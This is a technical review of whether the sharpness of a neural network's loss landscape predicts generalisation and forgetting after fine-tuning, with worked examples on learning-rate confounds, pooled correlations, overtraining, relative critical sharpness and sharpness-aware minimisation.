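- On a dataset of clothing images, switching off 70% of units with dropout gave a flatter but less accurate network than switching off 10%.
- Batch normalisation changed accuracy a good deal, while the eigenvalue stayed nearly the same at most learning rates.

When varying the learning rate produces the correlation, a large rate may improve accuracy by increasing flatness, or it may affect flatness and accuracy separately. The large-batch runs support the second explanation, at least when sharpness is measured by the top eigenvalue, because they became flatter without becoming more accurate.

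Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that large learning rates help mainly through the noise in small-batch training. The amount of noise also depends on the batch size, the momentum and, in networks with normalisation layers, the weight decay. Studies of sharpness commonly vary these settings. The high scores that Jiang and colleagues found for learning rate, batch size and weight decay may therefore largely reflect the same effect.

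Kaur and colleagues measured only the unscaled top eigenvalue, and they warn that the trace may behave differently. With batch normalisation, large learning rates improved accuracy even with batches of 5,000, so the counterexample depends on the architecture. But the link between learning rate and sharpness extends beyond the top eigenvalue and small image networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose, both in small networks and in the CLIP pool. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) finds that the largest stable learning rate in language-model pre-training is inversely proportional to sharpness.

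### Why fine-tuning can reverse the sign

Fine-tuning with a high learning rate can damage what a model learned in pre-training, a risk that training from scratch does not carry. In the CLIP pool, models fine-tuned with higher learning rates tended to be flatter, and they also had higher error on the shifted test sets. This would associate flatness with higher error on shifted images even if flatness had no effect. Error on ordinary ImageNet photographs did not rise with the learning rate in the same way, which fits the near-zero correlations between sharpness and error on those photographs.

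Andriushchenko and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it with the learning rate held fixed. A partial rank correlation would be a rough check. If S is sharpness, E is error and R is the learning rate, it is

τ(S,E | R) = [τ(S,E) − τ(S,R) τ(E,R)] / √[(1 − τ(S,R)²)(1 − τ(E,R)²)].

For ImageNet-R, one of the values of τ between sharpness and error was −0.51. As a hypothetical example, suppose that τ was −0.6 between sharpness and learning rate, and 0.7 between error and learning rate. The partial correlation between sharpness and error, controlling for learning rate, would be −0.16, so the learning rate would account for most of the apparent advantage of sharp models. Anyone with the 72 models could compute the real values.

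The best evidence that high learning rates damage language models comes from Rofin and colleagues. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters each on a dataset of assistant conversations, using a range of learning rates, and tested the models' general abilities on six other tasks. Even among models with the same fine-tuning loss, those trained with higher learning rates did worse on the other tasks, and their internal features had rotated further from those of the original model.

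Rofin and colleagues explain this by analysing a single update. As the step gets longer, the features drift roughly in proportion to its length, but each further increase in length lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of length α moves the features by α and lowers the loss by 10α − 5α². A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 1.8, so the features drift 0.11 per unit of loss reduction. A step of 0.8 lowers it by 4.8, so they drift 0.17 per unit. Reaching the same loss with the longer steps then produces about 50% more drift.

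Rofin and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2024) and Yano and colleagues (2026) that found sharper language models did worse after fine-tuning, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The learning-rate explanation predicts that sharper models will do better only in pools where the learning rate varies a lot and the test depends on knowledge from pre-training.

### Correlations within groups and across them

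The weak correlations for large transformers have other possible explanations. Transformers might differ from the convolutional networks in earlier studies, the datasets might be too large, or the models might be too far from a minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these explanations in a controlled experiment, training 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate over a factor of 100 and used three SAM strengths, including zero. Half the runs, chosen at random, used strong image augmentation, and half used mixup, which trains on blends of two images. They kept only models with a training error of at most 1%.

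For the ResNets, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within each of the four groups defined by augmentation and mixup. When they pooled the groups, the correlation mostly disappeared or reversed. The paper's main example, worst-case adaptive sharpness, had a τ of 0.30 with normalised logits and −0.36 without. The table gives the range of τ over all the pooled models, with 16 combinations of perturbation type and radius in each cell:

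| Sharpness | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Not scaled to weight size | 0.14 to 0.30 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Adaptive | −0.53 to 0.26 | −0.68 to −0.07 |
| Adaptive, normalised logits | −0.52 to 0.30 | −0.44 to −0.11 |

All 48 correlations for the vision transformers are negative. Within groups, only the transformers trained with augmentation showed a consistent positive correlation. Some had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness. So small datasets and low training error are not enough to make sharpness a good predictor, and a convolutional architecture was not enough for the pooled ResNets either.

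A small invented example shows how pooling can reverse a correlation:

| Model | Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1 | 8% |
| B | No | 2 | 9% |
| C | No | 3 | 10% |
| D | Yes | 4 | 4% |
| E | Yes | 5 | 5% |
| F | Yes | 6 | 6% |

Within each group, the flatter model in every pair has the lower error, so τ is 1. But in nine of the 15 pairs overall, one model used augmentation and the other didn't. The sharper model has the lower error in all nine, so the pooled τ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

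More groups make the problem worse, because a larger share of pairs then come from different groups. With four large groups of equal size, that share is about three-quarters. If sharpness ranked every pair within a group correctly and every other pair incorrectly, τ would be close to −0.5.

The learning rate and the strength of SAM still varied within each group. Sharpness followed the learning rate especially closely there, and large learning rates often help when training from scratch. The strong ResNet correlations within groups may therefore only reflect the learning rate's effect on both sharpness and generalisation, so they are not necessarily more reliable than the pooled value.

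The vision transformer results are consistent with this. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that without augmentation every run had time to converge, so the learning rate made no visible difference to test error. With augmentation, the training objective was harder to minimise and the learning rate still affected test error. Sharpness predicted test error only with augmentation.

### The starting checkpoint and the training loss

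Models fine-tuned from different checkpoints can have learned different things before fine-tuning, and this may affect test error more than anything that happens afterwards. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in two stages. The first stage used a fixed learning rate, often too large for the loss to converge, and the second continued training with a smaller one. They call these stages pre-training and fine-tuning, but both used the same images, so this is a simplified version of ordinary fine-tuning.

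They measured sharpness as the average length of the gradient over batches of training data. Multiplying this average by a very small radius ρ gives the worst-case m-sharpness at that radius. The measure depends heavily on the training loss. In a valley with curvature λ, a point where the loss is L above the minimum has a gradient of length √(2λL). A model stopped at four times that L therefore looks twice as sharp, even though the curvature is the same.

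To remove this effect, Sadrtdinov and colleagues compared all models at a training loss of 0.0006. Few checkpoints have exactly that loss, so the researchers interpolated between the checkpoints just before and just after it. For example, if the loss was 0.0008 at one checkpoint and 0.0005 at the next, the second gets two-thirds of the weight. If their test errors are 5.2% and 5.0%, respectively, the estimated test error at the target loss is 5.07%.

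Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that, among models that shared a first-stage checkpoint, sharper ones tended to have higher test error. The whole collection showed a loose trend in the same direction, but between models from different checkpoints the relationship could disappear or reverse. Models from two of the checkpoints had similar test error, although one set was on average almost twice as sharp. The paper concludes that there is no direct correlation across checkpoints. It gives a scatter plot but no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how often the flatter model would have higher test error.

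Their other experiments suggest why the start matters so much. When the first-stage learning rate was slightly too large for convergence, all small second-stage learning rates gave similarly high accuracy. The solutions were close together, with no rise in error on the straight line between them. With much larger first-stage rates, the second stage ended in separate regions of varying quality. The first stage therefore seems to determine which solutions the second stage can reach, and sharpness measured at the end gives little information about which ones those are.

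The same problem probably arises with real pre-training. Of the two pools of vision transformers, for example, the one that generalised better also had higher worst-case sharpness.

### The right measure depends on the data

Even with every training setting fixed, the best measure of sharpness can depend on what the network has to learn. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a diagonal linear network, which predicts

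β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, where βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ.

The weights are the u's and v's, and each coordinate works like the earlier two-weight example of rescaling. The loss is ½‖Xβ − y‖², where the rows of X are the training inputs and y is the vector of labels.

We assume that XᵀX is the identity matrix, which means the features are orthogonal and have the same scale. At a solution with zero loss, the Hessian splits into one block for each coordinate, with rows (vᵢ², uᵢvᵢ) and (uᵢvᵢ, uᵢ²). Each block has eigenvalues uᵢ² + vᵢ² and 0.

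To remove the effect of rescaling, scale perturbations to uᵢ by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and perturbations to vᵢ by the inverse. Both diagonal entries of the block become |βᵢ|, and its non-zero eigenvalue becomes 2|βᵢ|. For a small radius ρ,

average-case sharpness ≈ ρ² (|β₁| + … + |β_d|)

worst-case sharpness ≈ ρ² · max |βᵢ|.

The sum of absolute values, or ℓ1 norm, tends to be small for sparse solutions, in which most entries are zero, so average-case sharpness is a good guide to generalisation when the true β is sparse. The largest entry is small when a solution spreads its weight evenly, so worst-case sharpness is a better guide when the true β is dense.

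The derivation has a gap because only one β fits the data when XᵀX is the identity. With fewer examples than features, many solutions fit, but the features cannot all be orthogonal, so XᵀX cannot be the identity. The average-case formula still holds, because it needs only the diagonal entries of XᵀX to equal 1, but the worst-case formula becomes approximate.

The conclusion still holds in a small example with overlapping features. The training inputs are (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) with label 3 and (0, 0, √3/2, −√3/2) with label 0. The solutions (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both fit them perfectly. The table gives each solution's exact sharpness, in units of ρ², and its mean squared error on new inputs whose features are independent with variance 1.

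| | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case sharpness | 3 | 4 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 3 | 2.5 |
| Test error if the truth is (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 7 |
| Test error if the truth is (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7 | 0 |

Average-case sharpness picks the sparse solution and worst-case sharpness picks the dense one. Nothing in the training data says which is right.

Scaling each perturbation to the size of its weight, as adaptive sharpness normally does, replaces the ℓ1 norm with the sum of squares. The sum is 9 for the sparse solution and 4 for the dense one, so the dense solution now has the lower average-case sharpness too.

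Andriushchenko and colleagues then trained 200 diagonal networks with 200 coordinates on a task where 90% of the entries in the true solution were zero. Average-case sharpness with the ℓ1 scaling predicted test loss better than the ordinary trace did. The rescaled trace and the rescaled top eigenvalue could rank the networks in opposite orders. The best measure reached a τ of about 0.8, so it ranked about 90% of pairs correctly, but choosing it required knowing that the true solution was sparse.

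This model also suggests how forgetting could make a network flatter. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned a diagonal network that started with some features the new task didn't need, and large steps erased many of them. If the other entries stay about the same, setting an entry to zero lowers the ℓ1 norm and therefore the average-case sharpness. The network gets flatter but does worse on any test that depends on the lost features.

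### When data makes memorising easy

The arrangement of the inputs also affects whether low curvature prevents overfitting. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks whose largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η. It proves that if the inputs lie on a few m-dimensional subspaces, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m+4)), where n is the number of training examples. Halving this bound takes about 256 times as many examples when m is 2, and about 17 million times as many when m is 10.

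Inputs that lie on a sphere offer no such protection. Liang and colleagues construct networks that meet the same curvature limit but fit every training label perfectly, including the noise. A flat cut can separate any point on a sphere from all the others, so a ReLU neuron can be active on only one training example. It can fit that example's label while adding little curvature, because the loss is averaged over all n examples. A neuron whose cut passes through the middle of a cloud of points is active on many examples, so it adds more curvature.

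The same sharpness can therefore accompany learning on one dataset and memorising on another. The theorem covers small networks trained with squared loss, and nobody has shown where the internal features of a language model fall between these two cases.

### Conditions under which the flattest solutions generalise

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) reports a positive result for data from a multi-index model, in which the label depends on only a few directions of the input. The inputs are Gaussian, and the network has one hidden layer with enough neurons to fit every training label exactly. Sharpness is the trace of the Hessian.

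They deal with rescaling by replacing every solution with its flattest equivalent. A ReLU neuron with output weight a and an input weight vector of length 1 can be rescaled to have output weight a/α and an input weight vector of length α. Apart from constants, the neuron then adds a²d/α² + α² to the trace, where d is the number of input features. This is smallest at α² = |a|√d, where it equals 2|a|√d. The sum of these minimum values over neurons is proportional to the ℓ1 norm of the output weights, much as in the diagonal network.

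The first of Vardhan and colleagues' two main results concerns solutions that generalise badly because their hidden neurons are nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter. For ReLU networks, even after the best rescaling, these solutions are at least about √n times sharper than the lower limit for any solution, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, they are at least about 100 times sharper. They are sharper because the network has to fit the labels almost as if they were random, which takes larger output weights. Although rescaling can make a good solution look arbitrarily sharp, it can't make these bad solutions the flattest.

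The other result is that every solution within a constant factor of the minimum sharpness generalises if the network can represent the true function almost exactly and the labels have almost no noise. This supports the weak hypothesis, that the flattest models generalise well, but it can't be used to rank the rest.

The theorem allows very little label noise. With n examples and m neurons, the standard deviation of the noise can be at most about m^(−1/2) n^(−1/2−ε) for some positive ε. For ε up to ½, the theorem guarantees that the excess test loss shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−ε). With 10,000 examples, 20,000 neurons and ε = 0.1, the noise limit is about 0.00003 for labels of size around 1, ignoring constants, and n^(−ε) is still about 0.4. With more noise, every solution that fits the labels is about as sharp as one that generalises poorly.

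Their experiments used 500 examples, 100 input features and 5,000 neurons. They fixed the hidden neurons at various degrees of alignment with the true directions and solved for the flattest output weights. When the labels combined five directions, flatter solutions generalised better with every activation function they tried. With a single direction and ReLU neurons, the link between flatness and generalisation was weak, and some of the flattest solutions had high test loss. The link also failed for a function that a two-layer network can't approximate well.

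No known training algorithm is guaranteed to find these flattest solutions. Fine-tuned language models are also far from meeting the theorem's assumptions, since text usually has several acceptable continuations and fine-tuning rarely fits every token exactly. The theorem shows that flatness can identify good solutions despite rescaling, but it doesn't show that flatness does so in the pools of models people have measured.

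### Controls for each confound

| Possible cause | Control | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Compare models with the same rate, or compute τ within narrow bands of it | If flatness is how the learning rate helps, this removes part of the real effect |
| Batch size, momentum and weight decay | Fix them along with the learning rate, since they change the same noise | The result may hold only for those settings |
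| Augmentation, mixup and dropout | Count only pairs of models that share these settings | Other settings may still vary within groups |
| Starting checkpoint | Fine-tune every model from the same one | The sign may differ for another checkpoint |
| Training loss | Interpolate between checkpoints to a common loss | Models at the same loss may have forgotten different amounts |
| Data | Choose the measure and radius in advance, then repeat on several tasks | A new task may favour a different measure |

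Another useful test is whether sharpness predicts the outcome better than the learning rate and training loss, which take no extra computation to record. If sharpness adds nothing to them, there is no practical reason to measure it, however strongly it correlates with the outcome.

Comparing models only within groups need not lose much precision. Splitting 72 models into six learning-rate bands of 12 leaves only 15% of the pairs to compare. But if the models are independent, the average of the six values of τ has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with 0.08 for the whole pool.

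The 50 BERT models meet several of these conditions because they differ only in their seed, yet the sharper ones still did better on some unfamiliar sentences. Nobody matched the models' training losses, so that is the obvious next thing to check.

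## Sharpness before fine-tuning as a predictor of what follows

The sharpness of a checkpoint before fine-tuning might help researchers decide whether to fine-tune that checkpoint, what data to mix in and how large a learning rate to use. To test this, they measure the loss landscape before fine-tuning, or very early in it, and then check how much the model learns and how much it forgets. The starting checkpoint's sharpness can't explain why some models fine-tuned from it turn out better than others, because it is the same for all of them.

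The fine-tuning loss measures performance on the new task, and the pre-training loss measures how well the model still predicts the broad data it learned first. If the pre-training loss has almost no slope at the starting weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights by v, the pre-training loss rises by about ½vᵀHv, where H is its Hessian. A model should therefore forget more if its pre-training loss curves steeply along v, or if v is long.

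### Models with the same pre-training loss

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* by Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) is an early study of this kind. They found that language models with equal pre-training loss could perform differently on downstream tasks, and that flatter models tended to do better. Models also transferred better when pre-training continued after the loss had converged.

This result may not apply to today's large models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pre-training on web-scale data rarely converges, and they found that more pre-training in that setting sometimes made the fine-tuned model worse.

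### Longer pre-training, worse fine-tuned models

Springer and colleagues used public pre-training checkpoints from three language models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber (7 billion parameters). They fine-tuned six checkpoints of each model on instruction-following data and, separately, on data that teaches the model to handle images. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

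Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving with more pre-training. But after fine-tuning on assistant conversations, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Its score for following instructions was up to 3% lower, and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, was 2% lower. It performed only about as well as the checkpoint pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this pattern catastrophic overtraining.

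With image data, more pre-training still helped on the image tasks. But the longer-trained checkpoints lost more of their other abilities, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, this loss outweighed the benefit of the extra pre-training.

Only the last of the six OLMo-1B checkpoints was trained on more than 2.4 trillion tokens, so the evidence for the effect in that model comes from a single checkpoint. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at budgets up to 3 trillion tokens. This doesn't show that larger models are immune, because that model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 2,300 for the best OLMo-1B checkpoint. If the threshold depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 16 trillion tokens to reach it. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion,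 comes fairly close.

### Growing sensitivity to weight changes

Checkpoints from a single run also differ in their learning rate, which falls during pre-training. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters. They used six token budgets, from 4 to 128 billion, and the learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run.

The first experiment added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the size of each layer's weights at initialisation so that models received the same amount whatever their pre-training budget. The damage to the models' predictions on web text grew steadily with the number of pre-training tokens. But the unperturbed models improved with more tokens, so the quality of the noisy models first rose and then fell. With more noise, the decline began after fewer tokens.

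Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and didn't depend on the amount of pre-training. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning therefore moved every checkpoint about the same distance, but the checkpoints pre-trained for longer forgot more.

A lower learning rate can compensate for higher curvature. By the approximation ½vᵀHv, if the curvature along v doubles, the weights can move only 71% as far for the same amount of forgetting, so the learning rate has to fall by about 29%. The model may then stay too close to its starting point to learn the new task well. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each 30-million-parameter checkpoint, long pre-training eventually worsened predictions on web text for four of six fine-tuning datasets, and worsened performance on the fine-tuning task for two of the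 six.

These experiments are good evidence that longer pre-training increases sensitivity in small models. They are weaker evidence that sensitivity predicts forgetting, because both rise with the number of pre-training tokens. A stronger test would fine-tune checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens, with the same pre-training loss but different sharpness.

### Why a better model can have more to lose

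Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two d × d matrices. Pre-training teaches it one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pre-training loss by σ². If noise with standard deviation γ then hits every weight, the feature also adds at least 2dγ²σ to the damage. The net change is

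2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ.

Learning the feature helps the noisy network only if σ is greater than 2dγ². For example, four features might have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, with 2dγ² equal to 1.5. The table omits a constant that is the same in every row.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Damage from noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 6 | 11.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 9 | 10.25 |
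| 3 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 10.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The damage from noise is the network's average-case sharpness. It rises with each feature the network learns, because there is more for noise to spoil. The network with two features, which is neither the flattest nor the sharpest, performs best after perturbation. With less noise (2dγ² = 0.4), the last column becomes 6.85, 3.65, 3.05 and 3.00, and the sharpest network is the best. In this model, choosing the flattest checkpoint would be a mistake at both noise levels.

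Fine-tuning similarly moves each learned feature to the strength the new task requires, while features the network never learned stay at zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the pre-training task and the new task requires 1.5. After fine-tuning, the feature contributes 0.25 to the pre-training loss, compared with 1 if the network had never learned it. If the new task requires a strength of 3, the contribution is 4, so the loss would have been lower had the network never learned the feature. The break-even point is a strength of 2. The paper's theorem that overtraining is inevitable without regularisation assumes a mismatch at least this large for all the later features, which may not hold for real fine-tuning tasks.

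### Curvature does not explain all of the damage

Springer and colleagues tested whether curvature explains the growing sensitivity, since average-case sharpness is proportional to the trace of the Hessian for small perturbations. They took three 30-million-parameter models, pre-trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, and moved each model's weights along a random direction, comparing the actual loss with the loss predicted from the Hessian. The two agreed for very small movements, but for large ones the actual loss was substantially higher than predicted.

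Springer and colleagues got the same result along the straight line from each model to a version fine-tuned to classify news articles. At the fine-tuned end, the pre-training loss had risen much more than the curvature at the start implied. They conclude that growing curvature isn't enough to explain why longer-trained models are more fragile.

This counts against the trace and the largest eigenvalue as predictors of forgetting, but not against sharpness measured at a larger radius. In the noise experiments, which measured sharpness at a larger radius, sensitivity did grow with pre-training. A natural choice of radius is the distance that fine-tuning typically moves the weights, which can be estimated from a few earlier runs. There is no equally good basis for choosing the radius for finished models.

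The noise did not scale with the size of the trained weights, so some of the trend could come from changes in the scale of the layers. Repeating the measurement with adaptive sharpness would show how much of it does.

### Instability when fine-tuning longer-trained checkpoints

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied a related kind of fragility. They made two copies of a model, slightly perturbed the weights of one, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. They then measured the loss barrier between the two results, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line from one set of weights to the other:

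barrier = max over α of L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − αL(w₁) − (1 − α)L(w₂), with α between 0 and 1.

If the two models have losses of 0.2 and 0.3 and the loss peaks at 0.6 halfway between them, the barrier is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. A barrier near zero suggests that both models ended in the same valley.

For small image networks, longer pre-training made fine-tuning more stable. The effect was less consistent in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with public intermediate checkpoints, from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps. On two of five tasks, the longest-trained checkpoint had the largest barriers. Longer pre-training can also reduce stability when OLMo checkpoints are fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

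Kwok and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to their pre-training data and become brittle, and connect this to Springer's results. However, the MultiBERT models went through their data about 100 times, so the cause may differ in models trained mostly on fresh text.

A large barrier between fine-tuned models matters most when one wants to average their weights, because the average then works poorly. It doesn't mean that either model is bad, and greater differences between models can even help when one combines their predictions instead.

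Sharpness at the start also seems unlikely to explain the barriers on its own. In a simple valley too sharp for the learning rate, the two copies would separate exponentially, but Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in the distance between copies when they tracked an image network through training. In the fine-tuned language models, the final distance between the copies had little or no correlation with the barrier.

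### What makes one checkpoint sharper than another

Pre-training settings also affect a checkpoint's sharpness. The experiments in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* used mainly models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The loss landscape was very sharp just after training began, then flattened quickly. Later in training, small batches led to a wider valley and large batches to a deeper one after the same number of steps.

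The paper explains this with a quantity for each valley,

F = L + (τ/2) log det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom, H is the Hessian there, and τ is the amount of noise in training. The noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the long run, training ends up in a valley with probability proportional to exp(−F/τ).

Suppose one valley has a loss of 1.0 and a log det H of 10, and a flatter one has a loss of 1.2 and a log det H of 4. With τ = 0.1, F is 1.5 for the sharp valley and 1.4 for the flat one, so training ends in the flat one 73% of the time. With τ = 0.05, F is 1.25 for the sharp valley and 1.30 for the flat one, so training ends in the sharp one 73% of the time. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size would cause this switch. The derivation assumes extremely small steps and enough time to move between valleys, so it is only a rough guide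 to real pre-training.

The falling learning rate alone could therefore make later public checkpoints sharper, which affects the OLMo-1B comparison. The batch-size result also suggests a way to run the stronger test described above, by pre-training models with different batch sizes, selecting checkpoints with equal loss and fine-tuning them identically. The main experiments in this study did not include fine-tuning.

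### Relative critical sharpness

A more direct approach is to take the step that fine-tuning is about to make and check how far the model can go before it starts to forget. Kalra and colleagues do this with relative critical sharpness. Let Δ be the update direction computed from the fine-tuning data. The relative critical learning rate η_rel is the smallest η for which

L_pre(w − ηΔ) > L_pre(w),

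where L_pre is the pre-training loss. Relative critical sharpness is 2/η_rel. The search uses only forward passes, as for ordinary critical sharpness, but evaluates the pre-training loss instead of the loss that produced the update. One can also replace L_pre with the loss on any other task one wants to protect.

The quadratic approximation shows what this measures. If g_pre is the gradient of the pre-training loss and H_pre its Hessian, then

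2/η_rel ≈ ΔᵀH_preΔ / (Δ·g_pre), provided Δ·g_pre is positive.

The numerator is the curvature of the pre-training loss along the fine-tuning step. The denominator, Δ·g_pre, measures how well that step aligns with a pre-training step. If the numerator is 10 and the denominator is 1, relative critical sharpness is 10 and the largest safe learning rate is 0.2. If the denominator falls to 0.1 with the same curvature, relative critical sharpness rises to 100 and the largest safe learning rate falls to 0.02. If the denominator is negative, the pre-training loss rises immediately and relative critical sharpness is infinite.

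A high value can therefore mean that the landscape is steep or that the two kinds of data pull the weights in different directions. Both lead to forgetting, so the measure can still be useful, but it does not measure sharpness alone.

### Choosing how much pre-training data to mix in

Adding some of the original data to the fine-tuning set is a common way to reduce forgetting. Kalra and colleagues tested whether relative critical sharpness could be used to choose how much to add. They started from the final pre-training checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B and considered different proportions of web text from its pre-training data and new mathematical text. Without updating the weights, they computed the update direction for each mixture and measured how far the model could move in that direction before its loss rose on the web text, the maths text, GSM8K and MMLU.

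When the mixture was mostly maths data, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for web text than for the other tasks, so even a small step would make the model worse at predicting web text. Sharpness for web text fell as its share of the mixture grew, but sharpness for the maths text, GSM8K and MMLU rose when the mixture was nearly all web text. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, where no single task severely limited the learning rate.

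They then trained the model on 1 billion tokens with various data mixtures and learning rates. GSM8K accuracy was usually highest with little web text and a high learning rate, which took the model outside the region where its pre-training loss stayed low. MMLU accuracy held up best when the model stayed inside that region. The best compromise was a learning rate of 0.00003 with about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%.

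This result is promising because the prediction was made before the training runs and needed far less computation than they did. But it covers only one model and one kind of new data. The best amount of web text also depends on how much MMLU accuracy one would give up for a better GSM8K score. Someone who cared only about maths would choose much less web text than the amount at the crossing point.

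The crossing point may not reflect curvature at all. Suppose the update is a plain gradient step on the mixture, the web and maths gradients are perpendicular, and both losses have the same curvature in every direction. With a share r of web text, the two sharpness curves cross where

r‖g_web‖² = (1 − r)‖g_maths‖².

If the squared length of the maths gradient is 7/3 that of the web gradient, they cross at r = 0.7. Different gradient lengths could therefore produce the observed crossing without any difference in sharpness. Kalra and colleagues used AdamW, so this calculation applies only loosely, but comparing their prediction with one based on gradients alone would show whether measuring the landscape improves the prediction.

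In a second analysis, Kalra and colleagues used the broader mixture from OLMo-2's later training, which also includes encyclopaedia articles, academic papers and instructions. The curves crossed at about 60% web text, compared with the 47% that OLMo-2's developers used. Kalra and colleagues did not train a model to test this prediction.

### Basins and the survival of earlier abilities

Researchers often use the term "basin" for the region in which a model keeps its abilities. In *Understanding Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning from Loss Landscape Perspectives*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a "most-case" basin, for movement in most directions, and a "worst-case" basin, for movement in the most damaging direction. According to Kalra and colleagues' summary of the work, models that keep their earlier abilities through fine-tuning remain inside these basins.

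Peng, Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to safety in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They changed the weights of language models and looked at how far the weights could move before the models' safety behaviour broke down. A model whose weights can move further should tolerate more fine-tuning before it starts to comply with harmful requests.

Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, with a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and zero in all the others. A random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 on average, while a step of the same length in the steep direction raises it by 5. If fine-tuning moves the weights in the steep direction, even if nobody intended it to, a basin that is wide along random directions offers little protection. The worst-case basin gives a guarantee, but it may be so narrow that nearly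 all useful fine-tuning leaves it. Relative critical sharpness avoids both problems by testing the direction that fine-tuning will take, at least for its first step.

### Forecasts from a short trial run

*TuneAhead* uses flatness after a 100-step trial to forecast final performance rather than forgetting. All runs in its main test start from the same model, so differences in flatness come from the data and training settings, not the quality of the checkpoint.

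The forecasts are good enough to save a lot of computation. In one test, a full run went ahead only if its predicted MMLU score was at least 55%. This rule selected 36% of the held-out runs, including 94.5% of those that would have reached 55%. It saved 58% of the computation, even after counting what the trials used.

It is much less clear how much of this accuracy comes from flatness, because the paper's two main ablation studies don't isolate it. One compares forecasts from the dataset facts alone, the trial signals alone and both together. The other varies the length of the trial. A 100-step trial reduces the typical error from 3.50 percentage points, with no trial, to 1.47, and doubling it to 200 steps brings almost no further improvement. But the trial supplies ten signals, and this comparison measures only their combined value.

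The selection procedure discarded signals until removing any of the remaining ones would have raised the forecasting error by more than 0.01, apparently in percentage points. Flatness was among the signals kept, so it reduced the error by at least that much. This is a weak lower limit, because 0.01 is very small compared with the total error of 1.47.

A case study in the paper has the same limitation. The system correctly forecast that one run would fail, and low flatness was among the warning signs, along with an unsteady loss, many duplicate examples and many outliers. The researchers then lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser's momentum and cleaned the data, all at the same time. The MMLU score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%, but the improvement may have had nothing to do with flatness.

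The same kinds of signals also worked for other models, but with larger errors of 5.02 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 3.75 for the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B. The researchers had to train a new forecasting model for each, using 400 and 450 completed runs, so a flatness score that predicts failure in one model can't yet be used as a threshold for another. The most useful next experiment would be to remove only flatness from the signals, retrain the forecasting model for each of the three language models, and measure how much the error rises.

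## What training for flatness shows about prediction

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model to keep its loss low after a small change to its weights, chosen to raise the loss. Models trained with SAM often do better on held-out data, and researchers commonly cite this as evidence that flatness improves generalisation. Comparing runs with and without SAM can give stronger evidence than a correlation across finished models, because the researchers choose which runs use SAM. But SAM may also help for reasons other than flatness.

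### How SAM updates the weights

Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g and move the weights a distance ρ along it, to w + ρg/‖g‖, where the loss is usually higher.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point, return to w and apply the new gradient there.

In the two-weight network with loss ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)², the gradient at (2, 1.5) is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.1, SAM moves to (2.06, 1.58), where the gradient is about (3.56, 4.64), and applies that gradient to the original weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update takes them to (1.964, 1.454), compared with (1.970, 1.460) for ordinary gradient descent.

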